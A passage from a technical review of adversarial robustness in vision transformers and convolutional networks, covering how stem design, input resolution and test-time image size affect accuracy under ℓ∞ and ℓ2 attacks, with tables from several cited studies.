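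ConvNeXt-T gained far more than this against unseen attacks. After 300 epochs, the ConvStem raised its ℓ1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%, although its ℓ∞ accuracy hardly changed. Evidently, a network with small patches can resist the attacks used in training well enough and still be vulnerable to others. But separate patches are not always worse against unseen attacks. In Croce and Hein's experiment on ResNet-50, replacing the original convolutional first layer with a patch layer more than doubled ℓ2 accuracy. The original layer uses a 7-by-7 window followed by max pooling, so designs described as "convolutional" can behave very differently.

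### Coarse patches or unstable training

The rival explanation is that the PatchStem makes training difficult, and that adversarial training, which is harder than ordinary training, suffers more from this. Xiao and colleagues give good evidence for the first claim. They trained networks similar to ViT-S on clean ImageNet images for 50 epochs with two optimisers. The PatchStem networks reached 72.3% accuracy with AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, and 67.0% with SGD. The ConvStem networks reached 76.0% and 75.3%, and also tolerated a wider range of learning rates and weight decay.

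Adversarial training could well expose such a weakness. Singh and colleagues used one peak learning rate for all their main runs and reported a search over weight decay only for networks with a ConvStem. A PatchStem network tuned separately might close part of the gap. The isotropic networks gain most from a ConvStem, and Singh and colleagues also describe them as harder to train, so both explanations predict the ranking of architectures in the table above.

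Two observations suggest that stability does not fully explain the ConvStem's advantage. Starting from a good clean network should make training easier, yet pre-training widened the ViT-S gap from 2.6 to 5.2 points. Longer training should also help a slower-training model catch up, as it did in the clean runs of Xiao and colleagues, where the ConvStem's lead shrank from 3.7 points after 50 epochs to 1.0 after 400. In adversarial training, however, going from 50 to 300 epochs reduced the ConvStem's lead on ViT-S only from 4.8 to 4.1 points. Its lead on isotropic ConvNeXt fell by half, which fits the stability explanation better.

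The two explanations also overlap, because coarse patches may themselves make training unstable. Xiao and colleagues built intermediate stems that ended in a patch layer, and widened this layer from 2 to 16 positions while keeping total computation similar. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 75.7% to 73.8%, and the gap between the optimisers grew. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) instead attributes the stability of convolutional stems to the nonlinear steps inside them. The stem in that study still ends with an 8-by-8 patch projection. However, clean accuracy did not improve when Xiao and colleagues added a single normalisation and ReLU after an ordinary PatchStem.

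Adversarially training a ViT-S with one of the intermediate stems could help separate the explanations. This stem applies three small convolutions at full resolution and then cuts the result into 16-by-16 patches. In clean training, it reduced the gap between AdamW and SGD from 5.3 points to 1.7, so it removed most of the instability while keeping the coarse patch step. If the adversarially trained model matched one with the standard ConvStem, stability would be the better explanation, whereas a result close to the PatchStem would point to the coarse patches.

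The closest independent test uses a convolutional network. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different first layers and measured accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 on the full validation set. Halving the separate patches from 4 pixels to 2 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 31.9%. Keeping 4-pixel windows but letting them overlap raised it more, to 32.4% with a new window every 3 pixels, 32.8% with one every 2 pixels, and 33.2% with one at every pixel. In this test, overlap mattered more than patch size, at least below 4 pixels. However, a smaller stride also leaves more positions for the next layers to process, so extra computation may account for some of the gain. Singh and colleagues found no such benefit in ConvNeXt-T, where widening the first window from 4 to 7 pixels without changing the stride raised ℓ∞ accuracy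 only from 46.5% to 46.6%.

Peng and colleagues conclude that convolutional stems are better than patch stems, but their results depend on which convolutional stem they use. ResNet-50's original stem scored 30.6%, below the 4-pixel patches. Widening it from 64 to 96 channels raised the score to 32.1%, slightly above the patches. Removing the max pooling instead, and moving its downsampling to a later layer, raised the score to 33.1%. Small convolutions also don't always stabilise adversarial training. *RobArch* (2023) reports that shrinking the first window of ResNet-50 from 7 pixels to 5 or 3 made training with a one-step attack fail. The network learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to stronger ones.

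There is little evidence on transformers from other groups. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the ConvStem result of Singh and colleagues but does not retest it. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, includes adversarially trained ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 networks, which could serve as PatchStem baselines for a replication.

### The opposite result without adversarial training

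*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that convolutional layers in front of a normally trained transformer reduce its robustness. The study used AutoAttack with a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy, while a version that takes its tokens from a ResNet-50 kept 27.7%, despite having higher clean accuracy (84.0% against 75.7%). The tokens-to-token transformer T2T-ViT-14, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main blocks, kept 12.9%, compared with 48.1% for ViT-S/16.

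These comparisons use published networks that differ in more than their first layers. The ViT-S/16 in the study has 49 million parameters and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while T2T-ViT-14 has 22 million parameters and no such pre-training. DeiT-S/16 is a fairer comparison because it matches T2T-ViT-14 in both respects. It kept 30.2%, which halves the gap, to 17 points. The ResNet front end is also far deeper than a ConvStem; Xiao and colleagues count 40 convolutional layers in the hybrid design.

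*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) controlled the training better and found a small benefit from changing only the embedding of a normally trained DeiT-Ti. Accuracy under a one-step attack of one grey level rose from 22.3% to 23.2% with a convolutional embedding and to 25.4% with a tokens-to-token embedding. But clean accuracy rose by similar amounts, and a one-step attack can miss a weakness. In the paper's comparison of complete networks, a tokens-to-token transformer and DeiT-S have nearly the same accuracy under the one-step attack (40.9% and 40.7%), but under five-step PGD the tokens-to-token transformer reaches only 11.4%, compared with 16.7% for DeiT-S.

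Large patches can be an advantage when there is no attacker. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) put patch stems of different sizes on normally trained convolutional networks. Replacing one network's original stem with 16-pixel patches raised accuracy on images with altered textures from 10.6% to 17.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 78.5%. The larger patches may have made the network rely less on fine texture.

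The way networks use fine detail could also reconcile the findings on normal and adversarial training. When *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* restricted perturbations to high frequencies, at a radius of 0.003, ViT-B/16 kept 53.1% accuracy and the ResNet hybrid kept 29.2%. When it restricted them to low frequencies, ViT-B/16 kept 64.3% and the hybrid 81.4%. The study suggests that the hybrid's added layers pick up edges and other fine patterns, which improve clean accuracy but are easy to disturb. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, so an adversarially trained ConvStem may use only the fine detail that survives an attack. However, Singh and colleagues did not measure which frequencies their robust networks use.

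## Why a larger image can be easier to attack

Enlarging the image at a fixed patch size gives a vision transformer more tokens, but also gives the attacker more values to change. In many untrained networks, the damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do grows with the square root of the input dimension, so doubling the image's side length doubles the damage. A network does not have to be less robust on larger images, because it could shrink them before classifying them. Adversarial training sometimes produces a network at least as robust as one that does this, and sometimes one that is much less robust. Nearly all the experiments on this question use convolutional networks.

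### The square-root law

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the d input values. As with one row of the embedding matrix, the largest increase an ℓ∞ attacker can cause is then ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This estimate ignores curvature, so it can be too low. In one set of networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained, gradients at the clean images were on average only half as large as in their surroundings, but gradient size still closely predicted measured vulnerability.

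We now find how ‖g‖₁ depends on d. The gradient of an output score with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. Standard initialisation gives each weight mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its neuron. Products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected squared gradient is the sum of the paths' expected squared contributions. Each step along a path multiplies its expected squared contribution by 2/k for the weight and by ½ for the ReLU, which is active half the time, for a total factor of 1/k.

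If we walk backwards from the output, choosing one of each neuron's k inputs at random, the probability of taking a particular path is the same product of 1/k terms. Every walk ends at some input, so the expected squared gradients of all d inputs add up to 1. If this total is split equally among the inputs, each has an expected squared gradient of 1/d, and a typical gradient has size 1/√d. The sizes of all d gradients then add up to √d, whatever the network's depth and width. The gradient of the loss combines the gradients of the scores and scales in the same way.

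Going from 224 to 448 pixels quadruples d, so the predicted damage doubles.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- the network consists of linear connections and ReLUs, and each ReLU blocks half its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path crosses a layer twice;
- the weights have mean zero and variance 2/k, are uncorrelated within a neuron, and are independent between layers;
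- every input value reaches the output through paths with the same numbers of inputs per neuron.

A PatchStem meets the last condition, because separate patches treat every pixel alike. The rest of a vision transformer does not fit the theorem. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, have a fixed weight of 1, whereas the proof assumes random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect their reasoning to extend to residual networks but do not prove it. Attention fits even less well, since it computes the weights between tokens from the image itself. The √d law is therefore a plausible guess for transformers. Even where the theorem applies, it describes only untrained networks.

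Ordinary training may leave much of this sensitivity in place. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) attribute this to the gap between the number of values in an image (its ambient dimension) and the number of directions in which real images vary (their intrinsic dimension). For ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23 when the images grew from 64 to 320 pixels per side, while the number of values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Training on clean images does little to constrain a network's response in directions in which real images don't vary, but an attacker can perturb an image in those directions. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed for such an attack shrinks towards zero as the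 gap widens.

Their normally trained ResNet-18 networks did become more vulnerable at higher resolution. So did networks trained on MNIST digits with a wider grey border, which adds input values but no information. But Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three sets of small images and found that under most attacks robustness was also worse at the smallest sizes, perhaps because the networks overfitted.

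Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training should close the gap, because the attacked images fill a small region around each original in all d directions. They did not test this, and they note that covering so many directions would take much more data.

### Copied pixels and new detail

To test the effect of adversarial training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256. They copied each pixel into a block, so the larger images contained no new information. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, and spread out the convolution windows to cover the same part of the picture.

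After normal training, ‖g‖₁ on the test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy was the same at every size. Training against stronger PGD attacks reduced this growth until it disappeared. By then clean accuracy had begun to fall, but the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

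The perturbations in this experiment were tiny. The test attack had a radius of about 0.2/255, and adversarial training at a radius of about 0.03/255, less than a hundredth of the usual 4/255, nearly eliminated the growth with image size. If the result carries over to larger radii, standard adversarial training on ImageNet is already far stronger than needed to prevent this growth. There is reason for caution, though, because without adversarial training, gradients became independent of image size on the training images but kept growing with it on test images. A network can learn to ignore the extra dimensions around the images it has seen without doing so elsewhere.

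Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a b-by-b block does not change the best achievable ℓ∞ robust accuracy. A network can average each block and pass the result to a classifier built for the small image. An attacker who changes no pixel by more than ε changes no average by more than ε, so the large image can be at least as robust as the small one. It cannot be more robust, because the attacker can copy any perturbation of the small image into the blocks of the large one.

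In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove the corresponding result for ℓ2 attacks, where the radius has to grow by a factor of b. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to 56 and 112 by copying pixels. Normally trained networks became less robust as the images grew. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network doubled at each step, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

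Real detail breaks the symmetry. A network can still average a large photograph down to a small one, so the best achievable ℓ∞ robust accuracy cannot fall as the resolution rises. But the large photograph also contains information that the small one lacks, so it may rise. (This assumes that the small image consists of averages of the large one, which is roughly how most software shrinks images.)

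Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found such an improvement on real photographs. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12, collected about 80,000 images at 256 pixels, and compared networks trained on the originals with networks trained on shrunken versions. After normal training, vulnerability again grew with the number of pixels. With PGD training, however, the original images gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones. The networks had learned to use the extra detail in a way that withstood the attack, even though the attack could change more input values.

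When a network loses ℓ∞ robustness at a higher resolution, therefore, the cause is its architecture or training. A transformer with 16-pixel patches could process an image as if it were smaller by averaging blocks of pixels inside each patch and combining neighbouring tokens in later layers, but training is not guaranteed to produce this behaviour.

### Radii that grow with the image

The arguments so far keep the ℓ∞ radius fixed, which leaves the limit on each value unchanged. The other norms add up changes over the whole image, so the same radius means less change per value in a larger image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scale the radius with the input dimension:

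ε_p = ε∞ d^(1/p)

For p = 2 the radius grows with the image's side length, and for p = 1 it grows with the image's area. The table starts from the usual ImageNet radii at 224 pixels and keeps the budget per value constant.

| Image side | Input dimension d | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 2.00 | 75 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 4/255 | 2.29 | 98 |
| 288 | 248,832 | 4/255 | 2.57 | 124 |
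| 384 | 442,368 | 4/255 | 3.43 | 220 |
| 448 | 602,112 | 4/255 | 4.00 | 300 |

With a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by 1.3/255 at 224 pixels but only 0.66/255 at 448. With a fixed ℓ1 radius, the change per value falls to a quarter. A network could then appear more robust at 448 pixels only because the attack is weaker.

The √d law also depends on this convention. In the proof above, the squared gradients add up to 1 at any image size, so ‖g‖₂ stays constant. An ℓ2 attacker with a fixed radius would do no more damage to a larger image than to a smaller one, so the predicted growth comes entirely from scaling the radius.

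Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the scaling by pointing out that natural images have about the same average squared pixel value at any resolution. Scaling the radius therefore keeps the perturbation the same size relative to the image, which may be close to what people notice. Singh and colleagues use the same rule for ℓ2 but note that it could make the attack stronger, since a larger total budget also allows larger changes to individual pixels, or the largest possible change to more of them. At 288 pixels, for example, the attacker can move six values across the full range instead of four. The budget is unchanged as a share of the image, so this matters mainly if a fixed number of pixels can fool the network at any image size.

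### Does geometry make attacks unavoidable?

The √d law blames the network. Another line of theory holds that in high dimensions no classifier can be robust, because almost every point lies close to a boundary. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is a clear example. It treats images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and considers a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. If U is the highest probability density of that class, then a random image from it is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

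1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

A larger image can be easier to attack because, in a high-dimensional cube, nearly all the volume lies within a short distance of any region that fills half of it. That distance does not grow with the dimension d, although the cube's diagonal grows as √d. If the radius ε scales with the image so that ε² = dγ, where γ is a fixed mean squared change, the probability approaches 1 as d increases, however small γ is. This holds only if U stays bounded.

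U does not seem to stay bounded for real images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), whose bound appears above in corrected form, measured how much of the cube real image classes occupy. They generated at least 30,000 altered copies of the images in each class and computed the volume of a box that just contained them, aligned with the directions in which they varied most. They wrote this volume as exp(−λd) and found that λ increased with resolution. For a set of photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96.

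The density U must then be at least exp(λd), which outgrows the other exponential unless πγ is larger than λ. With λ = 0.80, γ would have to exceed 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half the full range. Most successful attacks in the same study needed a γ of about 0.0001 or less, so the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. Robust classifiers might still not exist, because the classes could be compact but too close together. The measured volume is also only a rough guide, since it depends on how the researchers altered the images.

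The theorem is even less informative about ℓ∞ attacks, because at a radius of 4/255 its bound is negative even if U takes its smallest possible value of 1. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they do not conclude that dimension is the main problem. In their experiments, networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks for MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, although the images have nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute the difference largely to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

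### Attacks on images from 64 to 400 pixels

With the theory inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much distortion an attack needs at different resolutions. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes;
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which of 10 generators made each one.

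One study shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. The 192 networks covered four architectures, each with ordinary training or one of three defences. The attack altered each image in small steps along the gradient until the network's prediction changed. The main measure was the mean squared error (MSE), calculated between the original and altered images, needed to fool a network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly.

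The table shows the most robust network for each dataset and size. The typical change (the square root of the MSE) and the ℓ2 distance are calculated from the MSE.

| Dataset | Distortion needed | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | MSE, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| | Typical change per value, out of 255 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | ℓ2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
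| Food-30 | MSE, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | Typical change per value, out of 255 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| | ℓ2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE, in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| | Typical change per value, out of 255 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | ℓ2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed for a successful attack fell 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels, but it did not remove the trend. On Food-30, it reduced the fall from 8-fold to 6-fold for ResNet-50 but left it at 14-fold for EfficientNet, another convolutional network. Forcing a particular wrong answer also became easier. On Food-30, this required an average MSE 3.6 times that of an unrestricted attack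 at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400.

These decreases are smaller than the √d law predicts. The number of values increased 39-fold, so under the law the ℓ2 distance would have stayed constant and the MSE would have fallen 39-fold. ResynthDB comes closest to this prediction. Its task probably depends on faint traces that each generator leaves in the image, which small changes can erase or imitate.

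The falls in robustness are also larger than they needed to be. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so a 256-pixel network could match the robustness of a 64-pixel one by shrinking its input first. On VegSeed that would give an MSE of about 667 millionths, nine times what the best 256-pixel network achieved. The match would not be exact, because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of plain averaging. These networks could therefore have been more robust at high resolution, but training evidently failed to find this solution.

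This seems to conflict with results from Singh and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks gained a little robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 when tested at 256 or 288 pixels. The choice of norm explains only a small part of the difference. A fixed MSE, like a fixed ℓ∞ radius, keeps the budget per value constant. When Singh and colleagues scaled the ℓ2 radius to do the same, the gains from higher resolution became marginal but did not turn into a steep loss. Measured by plain ℓ2 distance, the Food-30 networks would even appear to become harder to attack as the images grow.

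Separate training at each resolution is a more likely explanation. Singh and colleagues trained their networks only at 224 pixels and reused the same weights at other sizes, whereas the √d law compares networks whose weights are set separately for each size. Suppose a network scores local features and averages the scores over the image. Doubling the image side gives four times as many positions, each with a quarter of its former influence on the average, so the attacker's largest total effect stays the same. Retraining at the larger size can remove this protection by making the network more sensitive at each position. Real networks are not simple averages, so this explains only why reusing the weights might avoid the predicted growth.

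The adversarial training may also have weakened as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step covered an ℓ2 distance of 0.01, as in the usual form of ℓ2 PGD, no training perturbation could have an ℓ2 norm above 2. A perturbation of that size typically changes each pixel value by 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400. The training attacks would then have been much weaker per value on larger images, which could explain a good part of the trend.

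The two studies also measure success differently. Robust accuracy includes any benefit from higher clean accuracy, but the MSE figures leave it out because they cover only images that the network classified correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the high-resolution networks may remain more accurate overall at very small distortions. Finally, the increase from 224 to 288 pixels multiplies the number of values by only 1.7, compared with 39 in their study.

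Neither group adversarially trained a whole transformer at more than one resolution. Singh and colleagues tested robust transformers at several image sizes, but the weights came from training at 224 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used only one transformer, an image encoder from CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. They kept its weights frozen and trained a small classifier on top.

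### Perturbing before or after resizing

Most image pipelines resize a picture before passing it to the network, so an attacker can perturb it before or after resizing. If the pipeline enlarges the image, the attacker who acts afterwards is stronger. Ordinary bilinear interpolation turns any perturbation of the small image into a smooth perturbation of the large one within the same ℓ∞ limit. The later attacker can use all of these smooth perturbations and many others that vary from pixel to pixel.

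Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, compared attacks on small and enlarged images using a ViT-L/16 without adversarial training. The network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the task was to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which belong to other classes. Because the network takes 384-pixel inputs, each 32-pixel image is enlarged 12 times in each dimension. The score is the probability that the detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each dataset, and guessing would score 50%. Without an attack, the score was 98.0%. An ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 on the small image, before enlargement, reduced it to 93.1%. An attack with the same radius on the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values, reduced it to 41.3%. With a second scoring method, the figures were 97.1%, 90.1% and 71.8%. Fort used at most 128 attacked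 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

ImageNet photographs are usually larger than 224 pixels on a side, and benchmarks attack them after shrinking and cropping. Attacking the original photograph instead would give an attacker more values to change but no advantage under an ℓ∞ limit, provided that the pipeline shrinks images by averaging blocks of pixels. Each average can move by at most ε, which is also the limit for a pixel in the shrunken image, and shifting a whole block equally reproduces any change to that pixel. Under a fixed ℓ2 radius, attacking the original is weaker, because shifting every pixel in a b-by-b block has b times the ℓ2 norm of shifting one pixel of the shrunken image by the same amount.

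Robustness figures at different resolutions are comparable only if the attacks are applied at the same point in the pipeline. The CLIP networks in the study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized every image to 224 pixels. An attack on a stored image would control between 12,288 and 480,000 values, depending on the image's resolution, while an attack after resizing would always control 150,528. In both cases, the number of tokens would be the same whatever the original resolution.

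Conversely, resizing after the attack can add tokens without giving the attacker more values to control. If a pipeline enlarges an attacked 224-pixel image to 448 pixels and cuts it into 16-pixel patches, the token count rises from 196 to 784 while the attacker still controls 150,528 values. Since interpolation is linear, each token is a linear function of roughly an 8-by-8 block of the original pixels, with slight overlap at the edges. For the network, this is nearly the same as using 8-pixel patches on the original image.

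## Raising the resolution at test time

A network adversarially trained on 224-pixel images usually becomes slightly more robust when tested at 256 or 288 pixels, even though the attacker has more values to change. Singh and colleagues measured gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points in eight networks without retraining them for the new size. Convolutional networks gain at least as much as transformers, so the cause can't be specific to attention over more tokens. The most likely cause is that random cropping makes objects look larger in training than in testing, and a larger test image corrects this mismatch. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on robust networks.

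### Testing at a new size

Singh and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the input's side length from 192 to 384 pixels. To test at side H, they resized each photograph to H/0.875 pixels (256 for H = 224, 329 for H = 288) and cropped the central H-by-H square. The crop therefore shows the same part of the photograph at every size, but each object covers more pixels as H increases. They then attacked the cropped image, changing each value by up to 4/255. With 16-pixel patches, raising H increases both the token count and the input dimension.

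| Image side H | Tokens N | Input dimension d | Width of an object, relative to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 144 | 110,592 | 0.86 |
| 224 | 196 | 150,528 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 256 | 196,608 | 1.14 |
| 288 | 324 | 248,832 | 1.29 |
| 320 | 400 | 307,200 | 1.43 |
| 384 | 576 | 442,368 | 1.71 |

A convolutional network can process the larger image without modification, but a vision transformer needs new position vectors because it has learned only 196, one for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid. Interpolation treats these vectors as a small image with D channels and enlarges it, to 18 by 18 for a 288-pixel input. Each new cell gets a weighted average of the old vectors nearest to its position in the image. Along one side, for example, the centre of the fifth new cell coincides with the centre of the fourth old one, so it gets the same vector. The centre of the sixth lies 78% of the way from the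 fourth old centre to the fifth, so linear interpolation gives the fourth old vector a weight of 22% and the fifth a weight of 78%. Neighbouring tokens therefore have more similar position vectors than they did in training.

### Gains at 256 and 288 pixels

Singh and colleagues used a single, faster attack to search for each network's best size, then ran AutoAttack at that size. All eight networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The table gives accuracy at the best size, with the gain over 224 pixels in brackets.

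| Network | Best size | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 256 | 69.9 (+0.7) | 44.2 (+0.2) |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 288 | 73.7 (+1.2) | 49.3 (+1.2) |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 256 | 76.6 (+0.3) | 55.8 (+1.1) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 288 | 71.2 (+2.2) | 46.4 (+2.2) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 288 | 72.3 (+2.1) | 48.1 (+2.2) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 72.4 (+0.0) | 49.4 (+0.8) |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 288 | 74.8 (+1.9) | 50.8 (+1.3) |
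| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 256 | 76.9 (+1.0) | 57.3 (+1.2) |

These differences are small. On 5,000 images, the plain ViT-S's gain of 0.2 points is ten images, which could easily be chance. A gain of 1.2 points is 60 images. If one image in twelve switches between robust and not robust when the size changes, the standard error of the gain is about 0.4 points, so 1.2 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Choosing the best of several sizes inflates the gains a little, but the pattern recurs across the networks. Four large networks with only 50 epochs of adversarial training, two ViTs and two ConvNeXts, also peaked at 256 pixels in a test on 1,000 images.

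Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is the most useful comparison for the transformers because it has the same patches and grid as ViT-S but no attention. It gains 2.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ViT-S, so a larger grid evidently helps without attention. The extra positions may still matter, since convolutional networks also process more of them in a larger image and might benefit from pooling evidence over a finer grid.

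With a ConvStem, ViT-S gains 1.2 points from higher test resolution instead of 0.2, but the isotropic ConvNeXt gains the same amount with or without one. In slides on the same work, Singh and colleagues add that networks with a ConvStem lose less robustness at image sizes above the one where robustness peaks.

### Larger attack radii

The benefit of raising the resolution at test time shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem at five image sizes and four radii. The model's adversarial training used a radius of 4/255.

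| ℓ∞ radius | 192 px | 224 px | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At 4/255, the network gains 1.2 points at 256 pixels and is still 0.5 points ahead at 320. At 8/255, it gains 0.6 points at 256 pixels but loses 0.6 at 288 and 2.5 at 320. Singh and colleagues attribute these losses to the larger radius, which they say strengthens the attack at high resolution by more than the improvement in clean accuracy can offset.

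Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly separates the two effects. At 4/255, 73.9% of the correctly classified images survive the attack at 224 pixels and 74.5% at 256 pixels. At the other three radii, the shares for these two sizes differ by less than 0.3 points. So up to 256 pixels, the attacker gains almost nothing from the extra input values, and robust accuracy rises roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. At 8/255, however, the share that survives falls from 40.1% to 36.1% when the resolution is raised to 320 pixels.

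Even that loss is much smaller than it would be if the √d law applied to reused weights. Under that law, going from 224 to 320 pixels would make an attack at 4/255 as damaging as one at 5.7/255. Interpolating in the table, that would leave about 46% accuracy, but the network kept 56.6%.

A network trained at 8/255 might still benefit from larger images at that radius. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned several networks at 8/255 but did not report the networks' accuracy at other test image sizes.

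### Clean accuracy, object size and detail

At the larger image size, robust accuracy rises by about as much as clean accuracy in most of the eight networks, and ConvNeXt-T gains 0.8 points of robust accuracy with no change in clean accuracy. Images that a network gets right only at the larger size can add to robust accuracy, but they probably explain only part of the gain. They are likely to lie close to a decision boundary, where an attack at 4/255 would usually make the network misclassify them again, so on their own they should raise robust accuracy by much less than clean accuracy. The two gains have a correlation of about 0.8 across the networks, as one would expect if the larger image made objects easier to recognise with or without an attack.

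Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, give a reason why it might. In the usual training procedure, the software picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels, which magnifies whatever is in it. In testing, the software resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels and takes the central 224. If σ² is the share of the photograph's area that the training region covers, the same object appears in the two cases with sizes in the ratio

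size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

For a square photograph and a square region, with σ² uniform between 0.08 and 1, σ averages about 0.71. The average ratio is therefore about 0.8, so objects look a fifth smaller in testing than in training. Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, to 280 pixels, removes the average mismatch.

That is close to where the robust networks peak. The clean accuracy of normally trained networks follows a similar curve. Compared with 224 pixels, Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 1.0 points at 256 pixels, 1.4 at 288 and 1.3 at 320. The robust ConvNeXt-B gained 1.0, 1.8 and 1.3 points of clean accuracy at the same sizes. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) also supports the explanation. It trains one network at several resolutions at once, which raises accuracy at the high resolutions and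 lowers it at the lowest. Both effects weaken when the mismatch between training and testing is smaller.

For robust networks, though, this resemblance is the only evidence. Singh and colleagues call their basic augmentation a random crop but do not give its range of scales. If they cropped without magnifying, there would be no mismatch to correct.

The larger image also contains more detail if the original photograph is large enough. One way to control for detail is to enlarge images from *ImageNet-C*, a benchmark of corrupted images. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that these images are already cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information. Detail did help the adversarially trained networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but those networks had trained at the higher resolution. Singh and colleagues did not test enlarged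 images without added detail, so their results can't separate the effect of detail from that of object size.

### What limits the gain

Besides correcting object size, a larger input changes the signals that the later layers receive, which may lower accuracy before objects become clearly too large. In ResNet-50, the last step before the classifier averages each feature over a grid, which grows from 7 by 7 positions at 224 pixels to 14 by 14 at 448. Touvron and colleagues show that the averages become less spread out and fewer of them are zero, so the classifier receives values it was not trained for. Fine-tuning the last layers corrects much of this. Their ResNet-50 scored 78.3% at 320 pixels without fine-tuning and 79.8% with it. A short adversarial fine-tuning at the test size might likewise move the robust peak upwards.

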